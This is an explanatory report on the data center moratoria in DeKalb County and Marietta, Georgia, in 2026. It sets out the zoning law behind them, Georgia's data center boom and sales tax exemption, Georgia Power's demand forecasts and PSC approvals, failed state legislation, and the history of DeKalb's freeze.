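# The Data Center Pauses in DeKalb County and Marietta, Georgia, in July 2026

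## What a data center pause is and who can impose one in Georgia

In July 2026 two local governments in metropolitan Atlanta, Georgia, were turning away applications for new data centers. DeKalb County's Board of Commissioners had voted on June 9 to extend a freeze that began in July 2025 to September 30, 2026. Marietta's city council adopted a pause on July 8, to run through December 31. Both were moratoria, which are temporary orders by a local government not to accept or decide applications for a given land use.

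DeKalb's Board voted on June 9, after a public hearing, to extend the moratorium by 100 days, as WABE's *DeKalb County Commission extends data center moratorium* (2026) reported. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Data center moratorium* (2026) put the count at 5 to 2. The vote is easy to misdate because some news reports appeared in July, including Dukes (2026), *DeKalb County data center freeze extended*, which covered it for a local television station on July 2. Nothing points to a second vote in July. The moratorium already ran to the end of September, so the Board had no deadline to meet that month. DeKalb County's *Planning Commission Minutes* (2026) do record a July vote, but it concerned a permit for property on Loveless Place.

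Marietta's pause dates to the city council's unanimous vote at its July 8 meeting, according to the Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Marietta City Council tables approval of new data center* (2026). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Marietta extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026) reports that the council later extended the pause through the end of 2027.

### What the buildings contain

A data center houses computers, called servers, that store data and run software for people who are mostly somewhere else. The servers stand in racks, and network equipment connects them to one another and to the outside. Data centers range in size from a room in an office building to a campus of several large halls.

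Developers and utilities usually state the size of a data center in megawatts (MW), a unit of electric power, because the power supply limits how many servers a site can run. The disputed proposal in Marietta in summer 2026 was to turn a storage facility on Powers Ferry Place into an 18 MW data center, according to 95.5 WSB's *Marietta pauses new data center applications through end of year* (2026). Running at full power all year, an 18 MW data center would use about 158,000 megawatt-hours, roughly as much as 15,000 average American homes.

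Zoning officials tend to prefer square feet as a measure of size because floor area appears on a site plan and an inspector can measure it. The power a building draws depends on the equipment inside and can rise when the owner replaces it, so there is no fixed way to convert one measure to the other. DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment* (2026), which contains the rules its planners proposed, sorted data centers by floor area and by whether the site has its own substation. A "minor" data center had less than 20,000 square feet and no substation, and a "major" one had at least 100,000 square feet and a substation.

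A substation is a yard of transformers and switches that lowers the high voltage used to carry power over long distances to a level the building can use. A small data center can draw on ordinary local lines, but a large one generally needs its own substation and sometimes new transmission lines to feed it. This is one reason neighbors some distance from the site take an interest.

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which must be removed. One common method evaporates water in cooling towers, which uses up water continually. Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid between the servers and equipment that releases the heat outdoors. It needs far less fresh water, though the chillers and fans may need more electricity. If the power fails, batteries power the servers for the first moments while backup generators, usually diesel, start up. The generators then run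 until grid power returns. Operators also run them for regular tests, so they produce some noise and exhaust even in a year without a blackout.

### Who decides land use

Georgia's constitution gives zoning power to the governing authority of each county and city, and it lets the General Assembly, the state legislature, set the procedure. A county zones its unincorporated area, the land outside any city, and a city council decides zoning inside the city limits. The Public Service Commission, an elected state body, regulates electricity rates at Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility. Counties and cities have no power over those rates, so a local moratorium can keep out a building but can't change how the utility charges for power.

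DeKalb County lies directly east of central Atlanta and includes part of the city. The Board's freeze applies only in unincorporated DeKalb, so Chamblee, a city in the north of the county, needed its own. Its council adopted a 180-day moratorium on July 21, Rough Draft Atlanta (2026) reported.

Marietta is about 20 miles northwest of downtown Atlanta, across the metropolitan area from DeKalb County. It is the seat of Cobb County, which surrounds it. Cobb has a separate pause for its unincorporated land, and East Cobb News (2026) reported in August that county commissioners had extended it to February 24, 2027. Because of that pause, a developer whom Marietta turned away in July could not apply to the county instead. But each local moratorium covers only one of the dozens of jurisdictions in metro Atlanta, so the developer could still apply to another city in Cobb that had no pause.

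Each government's zoning code divides the land in its territory into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. Four terms from these codes come up in both disputes.

A use is allowed *by right* if the code permits it in a district without a public hearing or a vote by elected officials. The owner still needs building permits, which staff issue based on fixed standards. A data center can be allowed by right even if no one decided that it should be, as in Cobb County. The county's code dates from 1972 and has no entry for data centers. A commissioners' agenda item quoted by East Cobb News described them as "most similar to a private utility or a warehouse use", and Cobb permits both of those uses by right in its industrial districts.

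*Rezoning* moves a property from one zoning district to another, and elected officials vote on it after a hearing. The Powers Ferry Place proposal in Marietta was a rezoning case. If the government rejects a rezoning, state law bars it from considering the same property again for at least six months, according to Greene County's copy of the statute, *GA Zoning Procedures Act*.

A *special land use permit*, or SLUP, approves one use on one site without changing its zoning district. In DeKalb, the Planning Commission makes a recommendation after a hearing, and the Board of Commissioners decides. For the Loveless Place item, the Planning Commission recommended denial on July 7 and sent the matter to the Board's August 13 zoning meeting. DeKalb's proposed rules would have allowed a minor data center in an industrial district by right and required a SLUP for anything larger.

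A *text amendment* changes the wording of the code, and so the rules for every property it covers. DeKalb's proposed data center rules were a text amendment, which the Board rejected on June 23, two weeks after it extended the freeze. Marietta had no such rules either. In a July report on Powers Ferry Place, city staff wrote that Marietta's code does not define data centers or separate large ones from small ones, so the city reviews them under existing commercial categories that "may not fully address" their particular features (City of Marietta, 2026).

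### One application, before and during a pause

Suppose a company wants to build a 150,000-square-foot data center with a substation on a lot it owns in an industrial district of unincorporated DeKalb. Before July 2025, the county's code didn't define data centers, so planners would have had to match the proposal to a use it did list. If they had chosen one allowed by right, as Cobb's code would suggest, the company could have built the data center without a vote by the county commission.

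If the company brings in its plans on July 15, 2026, the planning department will not accept them. DeKalb County's *A Resolution Declaring a Moratorium on the Acceptance of Applications* (2025), an unsigned draft for one of the earlier extensions, shows most clearly what the freeze covers. It lists applications for special land use permits (SLUPs), rezonings, land disturbance permits (which allow grading and clearing), building permits, business licenses and certificates of occupancy. The City of Milton, a suburb north of Atlanta, put nearly the same list in its own moratorium. The list is long because a large building needs several approvals in sequence, and a pause on rezonings alone would miss any project that needed no rezoning.

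The DeKalb draft also bars officials from granting or denying permits for new or expanded data centers while the freeze lasts, so applications already on file would have to wait. Data centers operating lawfully on the date of adoption could stay open but could not expand during the freeze.

A moratorium generally doesn't affect a project that already has every permit, but it can stop one that has only some of its approvals. A company that has its rezoning but not its building permit, for example, still needs a permit the county has stopped issuing. Read literally, the DeKalb draft would even delay the certificate of occupancy for a finished building. Whether the county may do that depends on vested rights, a landowner's legal claim to build under the earlier rules. WSB-TV's *Another company says DeKalb leaders promised they could build a data center* (2026) reported that by August companies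 were complaining that they had invested millions before the county stopped them.

The pauses differ in which projects they cover. Marietta exempted the Powers Ferry Place application, which was already before the council, and postponed its decision on the case to August. Savannah drafted a moratorium for data centers of 10 MW or more and for conversions of industrial buildings of at least 200,000 square feet, with written criteria for exceptions and a clause on vested rights. DeKalb's draft has no size threshold. It defines a data center as a "physical room, building, or facility" that houses infrastructure for running applications or storing data. Read literally, this includes the server room of an ordinary office. The draft was probably not meant to cover such rooms, but its wording leaves it to staff to exclude them.

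Governments pause applications while they write new rules because Georgia courts generally judge a proper application under the code in force when the owner filed it. If a government announces stricter rules and then spends months adopting them, every developer has a reason to file at once, and the new rules come too late for the projects they were meant to cover. The Atlanta City Council (2026) explained this when it proposed a code change for another land use, self-storage. State notice and hearing requirements can take as many as 180 days, so it paired the proposal with a 180-day moratorium to "hold the status quo." DeKalb's process took longer. Its draft rules were before neighborhood advisory councils in August 2025, according to a staff report by DeKalb County (2025), and the Board did not vote them down until June 2026.

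### Where the power to pause comes from

Local governments treat a pause as part of their power to zone, although the zoning clause of the state constitution does not mention moratoria. The courts have accepted this view, within limits. Before the Milton City Council voted for a moratorium, the city's attorney, Ken Jarrard, told the council that such pauses were "a very common sort of thing."

A state statute, the Zoning Procedures Law, sets the procedure. Before a city or county makes a "zoning decision," it must hold a public hearing and publish notice of it, as Blackwell (2018) explained for the Georgia Supreme Court in *Hoechstetter v. Pickens County*. The notice runs in a newspaper between 15 and 45 days before the hearing, and a rezoning also requires a sign on the property, according to Kirk and Ajanaku in *Georgia Supreme Court Hoechstetter v. Pickens County Decision Poses Zoning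 Process Challenges*. Rezonings, special permits and text amendments all count as zoning decisions, which raises the question of whether a moratorium does too.

In *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems, Inc.* (2001), the Georgia Supreme Court held that a city could briefly stop taking sign applications while it wrote a new ordinance, without first giving the public notice required for a zoning decision. A trial court had struck down the sign ordinance of Roswell, a suburb of Atlanta, in November 1999, and the city council stopped taking applications for large signs until January 1 while it wrote a new one. A billboard company filed four applications anyway and sued when the city did not approve them. The trial court held the moratorium void because the city had skipped the statutory notice, but the Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Fletcher reasoned that the statute defines a zoning decision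 as a "final legislative action", and a short pause before a new ordinance is not final. Fletcher also reasoned that a hearing on the pause would have done the public little good, since there were no new rules yet to comment on, and that the city had held the hearing that mattered, on the new sign ordinance.

The ruling is narrow. Fletcher relied on the fact that the ban lasted about a month, covered only signs above a certain size and responded to a court order, and cited as a contrast a Minnesota decision that voided a nine-year hold on a building permit. DeKalb's freeze was already about eleven months old when the Board extended it in June 2026, and Marietta's first term was just under six months. Both are far shorter than nine years, but neither is easily described as a brief emergency measure like Roswell's, so a government that wants a pause of that length is safer if it gives notice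 and holds a hearing. DeKalb held one on June 9. Cherokee County, north of Cobb, approved a 30-day moratorium in July and scheduled an August 18 hearing on extending it, according to WSB-TV's *30-day data center moratorium approved by Cherokee County commission* (2026). Savannah scheduled its hearing before adoption, according to City of Savannah's *Public Hearing on Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026).

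The court in Roswell set no maximum length, and some Georgia legislators wanted one. House Bill 1315 (2026) would have capped a moratorium on zoning decisions at 180 days, barred a new one of the same type for a year afterward, and required 30 days' public notice. Owners could have sued for lost property value once a pause ran past the limit. Senate Bill 611 (2026) had the same structure, with a 90-day cap and 45 days' notice, and would also have required governments to publish evidence that a moratorium was needed. Under either bill, DeKalb could not have kept renewing its stop on rezonings and SLUPs into the summer of 2026. The caps on permit moratoria mention only commercially and residentially zoned property, so they might not have applied to a stop on building permits in an industrial district, though the government could still have faced claims for damages.

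A third proposal, House Bill 1442 (2026), would have exempted any site whose development the local government had already supported in writing and in good faith. None of the three appears to have become law. LegiList's *HB 1315* (2026) lists that bill as still in committee in February, and LegiList's *SB 611* (2026) lists the Senate version as in committee in March. HB 1442 got a little further, with a House committee favorably reporting a substitute version on March 6 (BillTrack50, 2026).

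## Georgia's data center buildout before the pauses

When Marietta's council paused applications in July 2026, metro Atlanta had more data center capacity under construction than any other North American market. The boom was recent. In 2023, tenants took up a net 18 MW of data center space in Atlanta, the size of the single project proposed on Powers Ferry Place. In 2024, they took up 705.8 MW, more than in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, according to GlobeSt's *Atlanta challenges Northern Virginia for data center leadership* (2025). Both figures come from CBRE, a real estate firm that brokers data center leases.

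In mid-2024, Atlanta ranked seventh among the main North American markets in completed capacity. But it was the only one with more space under construction than in operation, according to Metro Atlanta CEO's *Atlanta's Data Center Pipeline Hits Record High* (2024). As those buildings opened, Atlanta rose to second. It ended 2025 with 1,459.2 MW, almost 50% more than a year earlier, according to CBRE's *Atlanta Emerges as One of North America's Fastest Growing Data Center Hubs* (2026). By mid-2026 it had 1,803.2 MW, according to CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026). Northern Virginia had about two and a half times as much.

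The data center capacity under construction in Atlanta fell in the first half of 2025, then recovered to 2,076 MW by the end of the year and 2,882 MW by mid-2026. The mid-2026 figure was 52.3% higher than a year earlier and put Atlanta ahead of Northern Virginia for the first time (CBRE, 2026). *Atlanta's data center rush hits new peak* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports 3,968 MW for 2025, but that number equals the sum of CBRE's mid-year and year-end counts, so it probably includes projects under way on both dates twice.

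### Operating, under construction and proposed

No single count covers the whole state. CBRE's count covers metro Atlanta and consists mainly of space that operators lease to other companies. It usually leaves out data centers that companies build for their own use, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta surpasses Northern Virginia to lead US in data center construction* (2026). Georgia Power files a quarterly report with the Public Service Commission (PSC) on its large customers across the state, including those that have committed to take service and those still inquiring. The *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026) runs through March 31. The commitments it lists include company-owned campuses but not data centers that buy their power from electric cooperatives or city utilities like Marietta's.

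| Stage | Capacity | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Operating, metro Atlanta | 1,803 MW | CBRE, mid-2026 |
| Under construction, metro Atlanta | 2,882 MW | CBRE, mid-2026 |
| Data centers committed to Georgia Power, ground broken | 8,070 MW (18 customers) | Georgia Power, March 31, 2026 |
| Data centers committed to Georgia Power, construction not begun | 3,680 MW (8 customers) | Georgia Power, March 31, 2026 |
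| Large projects of all kinds with no commitment | about 60,700 MW | Georgia Power, March 31, 2026 |

Some buildings appear in both companies' counts, so adding the rows does not give a state total. Inside Climate News' *Bills to Protect Ratepayers From Data Centers Fail in Georgia Legislature* put the number of facilities statewide at more than 100.

Georgia Power's figures also reflect what customers expect to need by the mid-2030s, which is far more than they use today. The largest data center on the list, which first took power in 2024, has an announced load of 1,429 MW and is scheduled for 768 MW in 2026. All 31 committed customers, five of them industrial plants, are scheduled for a total of about 1,900 MW in 2026, out of an eventual 12,400 MW.

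On April 23, Georgia Power (2026) announced that 32 customers had committed to about 15,600 MW, one customer and 3,200 MW more than on March 31. The new customer was almost certainly OpenAI. In July, OpenAI announced a $20 billion data center near Savannah that would need 3,200 MW, about the output of three nuclear reactors at Georgia Power's Plant Vogtle, according to *Southern Company's data center pipeline keeps filling up* (Swartz, 2026).

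The 60,700 MW with no commitment is nearly three times the capacity of Georgia Power's whole system in 2025. Most of these projects had not advanced past technical review, so the figure reflects inquiries more than construction plans.

None of these counts separates AI from other computing. Georgia Power's project list groups all data centers under "Data Center/Crypto," which makes up about 95% of the load that large customers have committed to. CBRE attributes the demand to AI and large cloud companies without dividing it between them. The most specific evidence is from 2024, when companies that rent out graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, spurred record leasing in Atlanta, according to CommercialSearch's *This Market Tops the Nation for Data Center Absorption*. AI probably accounts for most of the growth since 2023, but any exact percentage for Georgia would be a guess.

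### Why developers chose metro Atlanta

Atlanta was already the sixth-largest data center market in 2022, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data centers in Georgia*. Its good network connections help explain that rank, because many of the Southeast's long-distance fiber routes meet there. But those connections were in place long before the boom, so they do not explain the surge that followed.

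Available land also helps explain Atlanta's data center growth. CBRE blamed limits on land and permits for slower growth in Northern Virginia in early 2026, but developers around Atlanta could still find large sites in the outer counties. Henry County, south of the city, had more than 500 MW of data center projects under way by mid-2024.

Power seems to have mattered most. In 2025, Mike Lash, who runs data center deals for CBRE in Atlanta, said the city's attractions were reliable power infrastructure and a business-friendly environment. In September 2026 he told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that power was the market's "only limitation." Georgia Power plans supply, builds power plants and sells electricity under one regulator, so a developer can negotiate a supply years ahead with a single company. CBRE attributed much of Atlanta's growth to the PSC's approvals of new power plants. CBRE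 earns money from this market and has reason to praise it, but its account fits the fact that developers signed contracts for power well before they needed it.

The industry also credits the state's tax policy. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* listed tax incentives and available construction labor among Georgia's attractions. The sales tax exemption is the only attraction whose effect the state has tried to measure.

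### The sales tax exemption

Georgia's legislature created the exemption in 2018 with little controversy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*. Data centers that meet minimums for investment and job creation pay no state or local sales tax on servers and related equipment or on some construction materials. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explained that the exemption runs to December 31, 2031. Servers need replacing every few years, so data centers keep saving money long after they open.

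University of Georgia researchers who evaluated the exemption for the state auditor estimated that 70% of Georgia's data centers would exist without it (Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, 2025, revised January 2026). The exemption cost the state $474.2 million in revenue in fiscal year 2025. The 30% of activity that the researchers credited to it supported 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 jobs running data centers, and added about $1.26 billion to the state's economy. That activity returned $41.5 million in state taxes, less than a tenth of the exemption's cost. The researchers called the results mixed on one of the law's aims, steering data centers to rural counties with fewer than 50,000 people.

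These results are only as reliable as the 70% figure, which is an estimate of what companies would have done without the exemption. If the true share is lower, the exemption caused more growth than the study found. But even if every data center in Georgia had come because of the exemption, the taxes returned would be about $138 million, a little over three times the study's figure and still well short of the cost.

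The cost has since grown. Inside Climate News reported that state estimates put the loss at about $2.5 billion for fiscal year 2026 and $3 billion for 2027. Those estimates include local taxes, which the $474.2 million figure for 2025 leaves out. Local sales taxes in Georgia are usually about as high as the state's 4%, so including them would roughly double the 2025 figure. The rest of the increase must come from faster buying or a different method of estimation.

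Lawmakers first tried to rein in the exemption in 2024, when they passed a bill to suspend it, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill. Kemp argued that it would undermine investments tech companies had already made, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Senate votes to claw back data center tax breaks* (2026). Kemp also cited a recent extension of the tax break in his veto message, according to ABC News' *Georgia lawmakers vowed to restrain tax breaks*.

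Repealing the exemption would not necessarily end tax breaks for data centers, because they can also use a separate one for technology companies that spend at least $15 million a year on computer equipment. That tax break expires in 2028. If lawmakers renewed it and let the data center exemption lapse in 2031, data centers would switch to it, according to a state-commissioned study described by Tagami (2026) in *Computer equipment tax break yields little return for Georgia*. The computer equipment tax break already costs the state $144.6 million in 2026 and brings in less than $3 million in new tax revenue.

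### How Georgia Power forecasts demand

Power plants take years to build, so Georgia Power has to estimate demand before most of the customers exist. It starts with its pipeline, a list of projects it might supply. Customers with projects in technical review have made no commitment. They commit by signing a request for service and later a contract for electric service. As of March 31, 2026, Georgia Power had contracts with 22 customers for about 9,600 MW and signed requests from nine for about 2,800 MW.

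Many projects in the pipeline will shrink, start late or go to another state, so Georgia Power discounts the total to produce what it calls a risk-adjusted forecast. In 2025 that forecast showed 8,448 MW of growth between the winters of 2025–26 and 2030–31, according to *Georgia Power files 2 gigawatts of new customer contracts*. The size of the discount therefore determines how many power plants the company asks for. Georgia Power treats the modeling as a trade secret, according to GPB News' *Georgia PSC gives the greenlight* (2025), so outsiders cannot easily check the forecast until actual demand is known.

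In 2022, Georgia Power expected to need 400 MW of additional generation over seven years. A year later it expected to need 6,600 MW, and by 2025 the estimate was 8,500 MW, according to the Georgia PSC's *2025 Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025). The company had about 22,000 MW in use at the time.

In January 2025 the PSC adopted rules meant to make data centers pay for what the utility builds for them. Georgia Power may now require longer contracts and minimum bills from new large customers, and it must show the PSC each new data center contract at least 30 days before signing. To stay in the long-term pipeline, projects must also make financial commitments and show that their infrastructure is ready, according to Georgia Power (2025). These requirements should make it harder for a developer with only an option on land to inflate the forecast.

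### What the PSC approved

The PSC approves new capacity in stages. Every three years, Georgia Power files an integrated resource plan that forecasts demand and proposes how to meet it. After hearings on the 2025 plan, commissioners ruled in July 2025 that the company could propose at least 6,000 MW of new generation, and another 2,500 MW if it proved the need. Georgia Power then chose projects through competitive bidding open to any kind of power source and asked the PSC to certify them. Certification lets the utility build a plant, or buy its output, for its customers.

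The request, filed on July 30, 2025, was for 9,885 MW. About two-thirds was from gas-fired units and the rest from batteries, some paired with renewable power, according to Perkins Coie's *Georgia Public Service Commission approves Georgia Power's major generation expansion*. Rocha (2025), in *Georgia regulators approve massive power grid expansion to serve data centers*, counted five new gas plants. E&E News' *PSC approves huge electricity addition for utility Georgia Power* compared the total to all the power plants in Maryland.

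The PSC's own staff at first recommended approving only about 3,000 MW, with more to follow if data centers made firm commitments, according to the environmental group NRDC's *Georgia Commission OKs Largest-Ever Energy Request Dominated by Speculated Data Centers*. They worried that Georgia Power might build plants for customers who never came. In December, staff settled with the company. Georgia PSC (2025) announced that Georgia Power would get the full amount and had agreed in return to cover the cost of the new plants in 2029 through 2031 if data centers did not.

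All five commissioners voted for the settlement on December 19, 2025. Amy (2025) reported in *Georgia regulators approve 50% power capacity boost* that construction would cost $16.3 billion, but that PSC staff estimated customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the coming decades, including interest and the utility's profit. Amy attributed about 80% of the capacity to data centers, and NRDC attributed 90%. The commissioners were all Republicans, and two had just lost their seats to Democrats who opposed the plan and took office on January 1. Opponents asked for a delay, and the commissioners refused.

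After the vote, Commissioner Tim Echols, one of the two who had lost, said it had "resolved our power needs until 2031." About seven months later, in July 2026, Chris Womack, chief executive of Georgia Power's parent, Southern Company, told investors that the OpenAI contract had pushed commitments about 1,000 MW past the approved capacity, Swartz reported. In April, Georgia Power had already sought another 2,000 to 6,000 MW for 2032 and 2033. The PSC then approved 1,137 MW of solar purchases, according to *Georgia Power gets approval for 1.14GW of new solar agreements* (Pattanaik, 2026), published in September.

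### Whether the forecast is too high

Critics of the December decision said that too much of the expected demand was speculative. Utility Dive reported that projects totaling 14,300 MW dropped out of the pipeline in the third quarter of 2025, while only about 6,800 MW of new ones came in. *Georgia's Lame-Duck Utility Commission OKs Massive, Pricey Gas Buildout* (St. John, 2025) reported that Georgia Power had lowered its own data center projections in the weeks before the vote. Bob Sherrier, a lawyer for some of the opponents, said that the need for 10,000 MW was not there and "may never be."

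The opponents also worried about the longer term, because new gas plants take more than 40 years to pay off and the company's guarantee covers three years. Peter Hubbard, one of the two incoming Democrats, compared the plan to taking out a mortgage to build an addition for a new roommate, who might move out in ten years and leave the owner with the mortgage.

Georgia Power replied that weak projects were leaving while serious ones moved ahead. In the same quarter that the pipeline shrank, the number of committed customers rose from 26 to 28, and their commitments reached 11,000 MW. The load of projects that had broken ground nearly doubled, from 3,721 to 7,313 MW. PSC staff said that if demand still fell short, the utility would have to drop agreements to buy wholesale power, close its least efficient plants and look for other customers. The PSC could also alter or reverse its approval of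 the new plants, but canceling a plant saves much less once the utility has built most of it.

So far the near-term forecast has held up better than critics expected. By July 2026 Georgia Power had signed contracts for roughly 8,000 of the 10,000 MW, not counting OpenAI's. In the first quarter of 2026, 12,600 MW entered the pipeline and 2,900 MW left it. Southern's electricity sales to data centers in the second quarter were 55% higher than a year earlier. The contracts resolve the complaint that customers had not signed up, but Hubbard's objection remains open because most of the contracted load is not yet on the system and nobody can know in 2026 whether it will still be there in 2045.

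The OpenAI contract makes the forecast depend more on a single company, which now accounts for about a fifth of the committed load. Georgia Power submitted the 3,210 MW contract to PSC staff on July 27. In August, Democratic commissioners called the deal risky for residential customers (Kann, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center*), but the contract counted as approved on August 26, 30 days after it was submitted (Georgia Power, 2026, *Executed Large Load Contract Filing*). The deal gives the utility some room because it includes 1,000 MW of "flexible demand response" for times of peak demand (Lutz, 2026, *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW*).

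Democrats won a 3–2 majority on the PSC in November 2026, according to *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* (Swartz, 2026), so later requests will go to a different commission. Their candidates had campaigned against high power bills and for closer scrutiny of data center contracts.

### The 2026 legislative session

DeKalb County held back its own data center rules to see what the General Assembly would do in 2026. Lawmakers filed bills on the tax exemption, who pays for new power plants, and a statewide pause, but passed none of them before adjourning early on April 3.

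*House Bill 1012*, by Romman, Ridley and colleagues, would have barred every Georgia county and city from issuing permits, licenses or certificates for building a data center until March 1, 2027, much as DeKalb had done in its unincorporated area. Permits issued before July 1, 2026 would have stayed valid. The bill called data centers "a valuable economic resource" but said the state needed time to understand their effects on natural resources. It had Democratic backing in a heavily Republican legislature and never reached a final vote. Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Democrat, also campaigned on a temporary statewide moratorium and won the governorship in November.

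The tax exemption came closer to repeal, because many Republicans had turned against it. Ending it would have helped pay for Senate Bill 476, an income tax cut that the Senate passed 32–18 on February 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Senate Votes to Slash Income Tax, End Data Center Breaks* (2026). On March 6 the Senate passed Senate Bill 410 with 32 votes. The bill would have repealed both the data center and the computer equipment exemptions, let companies keep certificates they already held, and set terms for power contracts with large customers. Its last recorded action is a second reading in the House on March 10, according to FastDemocracy's *State Sales and Use Taxes* (2026). House members were writing their own income tax bill and left the data center exemption off their list of tax breaks to cut, which ended the repeal effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data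 Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push*.

The other tax bills also failed. Senate Bill 408, which would have ended the exemption on January 1, 2027, died in committee, according to BillTrack50's *GA SB408* (2026). Senate Bill 436 would have stopped the state from issuing new exemption certificates for a year from July 2026, and House Bill 559 would have ended the tax breaks by December 2026. The exemption remains in force through 2031. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said that repeal would have signaled "that Georgia is closed for business." Her warning is hard to reconcile with the audit's finding that most of the data centers would have come anyway.

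Consumer groups supported Senate Bill 34, by the Republican senator Chuck Hufstetler, which would have barred Georgia Power from charging residential customers for any cost of serving data centers. In February a committee replaced its text with language that Georgia Power and the Data Center Coalition preferred. Hufstetler tried to restore the original on the Senate floor, but the chamber abruptly adjourned before a vote, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers leave data center tax breaks intact, punt on energy costs* (2026). The House passed a milder measure, House Bill 1063, which would have set requirements for the utility's contracts with data centers, but the Senate did not bring it to a final vote. Georgia Power said PSC rules already made large users pay more. Critics replied that a later commission could change those rules but would have to follow a law.

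Lawmakers also did not pass bills that would have required data centers to disclose their water and electricity use and stopped local governments from signing agreements to keep those figures secret. A county would want those figures when writing its own rules.

Like DeKalb, Athens-Clarke County had waited. Most of its commissioners wanted to see the outcome before acting, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026). On April 7, four days after the session ended, they adopted data center rules and asked their planners to draft stricter ones.

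## DeKalb County's first freeze and its extensions, July 2025 to May 2026

Before July 2025, county planners decided how DeKalb treated a proposed data center, because the 2015 zoning code had no entry for one.

### How planners filled the gap

Shadowbox Studios, a film company with about 155 acres of industrial land in south DeKalb, asked the county about data centers three times between 2023 and 2025. In June 2023 Robert Satterwhite, a senior planner, first compared a data center to a broadcasting studio, then decided two days later that it was a communications use, which the code allows by right in the county's two industrial districts. Zoning Administrator Rachel Bragg wrote in April 2024 that a data center would count as a communication utility or a warehouse, depending on its details, and that the industrial districts allowed both. In February 2025 the planning department confirmed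 in a formal letter that Shadowbox's zoning permitted a data center. The correspondence appears in DeKalb County's *Planning Department Staff Analysis* (2026), the file on Shadowbox's later appeal against the freeze.

Planners knew that the code needed a separate entry for data centers. Satterwhite wrote in 2023 that a text amendment would be useful "in the near future." In February 2025 Cedric Hudson, the interim planning director, wrote that staff had nearly finished researching the effects of allowing data centers across the county. But the department did not plan to start the formal amendment process until August 2025.

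By then developers were planning much larger projects. In March 2024 Shadowbox asked Georgia Power for 651 MW, enough for seven 93 MW buildings. That was about 36 times the size of the Powers Ferry Place proposal in Marietta. On the planners' reading of the code, Shadowbox could have built all seven buildings without a vote by the Board of Commissioners. In July 2025 several commissioners said they had seen growing interest from data center developers, according to WSB Radio's *DeKalb County Commission approves a 100-day moratorium on data center applications*.

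### The proposed campus near Ellenwood

The project that drew the most opposition was on residential land. In June 2025, PCC-DeKalb, which owns about 95 vacant acres near Ellenwood, applied to build a data center campus there (PCC-DeKalb, 2025). The site is in southwest DeKalb at the Clayton County line and is surrounded by single-family homes. The plan called for three two-story buildings totaling about 1 million square feet and an outdoor substation, according to WABE's *1 million square-foot data center proposed in South DeKalb*. The existing zoning would allow 204 houses and 63 townhomes on the land, according to *DeKalb County delays final vote on data-center rules* (2025), from the local news blog PRISM DeKalb.

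Some opponents and Arabia Alliance's *AI Data Centers In DeKalb* put the campus at 2 million square feet. Jan Dunaway, an opponent who grew up in the area, wrote that the developer had given that figure at a Board meeting. The smaller figure may count only one floor of each two-story building. The developer later offered to cap the project at 1,050,000 square feet "of two-story building space," which could mean the area of both floors or of only one.

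PCC-DeKalb asked for a special land use permit (SLUP) for "utility structures for the transmission or distribution of services." The land lies in Tier 5 of the Bouldercrest Overlay District, where extra zoning rules protect single-family neighborhoods. The wording mattered because Tier 5 bans offices, storage and industry but allows utility structures with a SLUP. County planners had accepted the comparison to a utility for Shadowbox's industrial land, but they decided that the Ellenwood campus was closer to warehousing and storage, which Tier 5 prohibits.

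The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, since Bragg had named both utilities and warehouses as comparisons in 2024. In an industrial district, either comparison led to approval. In Ellenwood, the county could consider the project under one comparison but had to refuse it under the other, and the code contained no test for choosing between them.

A community council, one of the county's five citizen review panels, voted 6 to 3 in August 2025 to recommend denying the proposal, and the Planning Commission voted 7 to 1 to do the same on September 9, according to DeKalb County (2026). Planning staff first recommended a 30-day delay, then recommended denial in November. The Board of Commissioners postponed the case on September 30, and on November 20 it voted 4 to 0 to postpone it again, to January 13. Commissioner Nicole Massiah, whose district includes the site, did not want to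 vote on any data center until the county had rules. The Board made no final decision in January, and the case was still open in May.

Dunaway's letter to planners also objected that the site plan showed a water line coming from Clayton County, though that county's water authority said the developer had not contacted it. According to Dunaway, the developer's lawyer had also said that Clayton County would allow access by Old Field Road, but Clayton officials denied it. That access mattered more because the developer had promised not to use Loveless Place, the street on the DeKalb side. In June 2026 a Clayton commissioner's aide confirmed to DeKalb that neither the water authority nor the transportation department had approved the project.

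On May 8, 2026, Brett Embry of E-Data Company, the firm developing the campus, asked planners to revise their report. Embry objected to the comparison with a warehouse because it implied constant truck traffic. A data center would bring fewer cars than the 300 or so homes the land was zoned for, Embry argued, and the county's own traffic engineer had seen no problem. Embry also offered conditions for the permit:

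- closed-loop cooling;
- an average noise limit of 55 decibels at night, measured at the boundary with residential property;
- about 40 acres left undisturbed;
- buildings at least 300 feet from homes in DeKalb and 250 feet from homes in Clayton County.

Embry wanted the staff report to state that these conditions matched the county's proposed data center rules or were stricter. Their requirement for distance from homes was weaker than the one in the draft before the Board in December 2025, which was generally 500 feet. Another condition would have let the permit override any conflicting part of the zoning code. If the county had approved the permit on those terms and then adopted a 500-foot buffer, the developer could have argued that the buffer did not apply.

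### The first 100 days

Commissioner Ted Terry, whose larger "super district" also includes the Ellenwood site, proposed the moratorium. At the July 8, 2025 meeting, he cited a recent application in the Bouldercrest Overlay District, almost certainly for the Ellenwood campus. Terry argued that the county had no rules for the noise, lighting or environmental effects of data centers and needed to stop taking applications while planners wrote some. This account comes from Citizen Portal's *DeKalb County Commissioners propose moratorium on new data centers amid zoning debate* (2025), a machine-made summary of the meeting.

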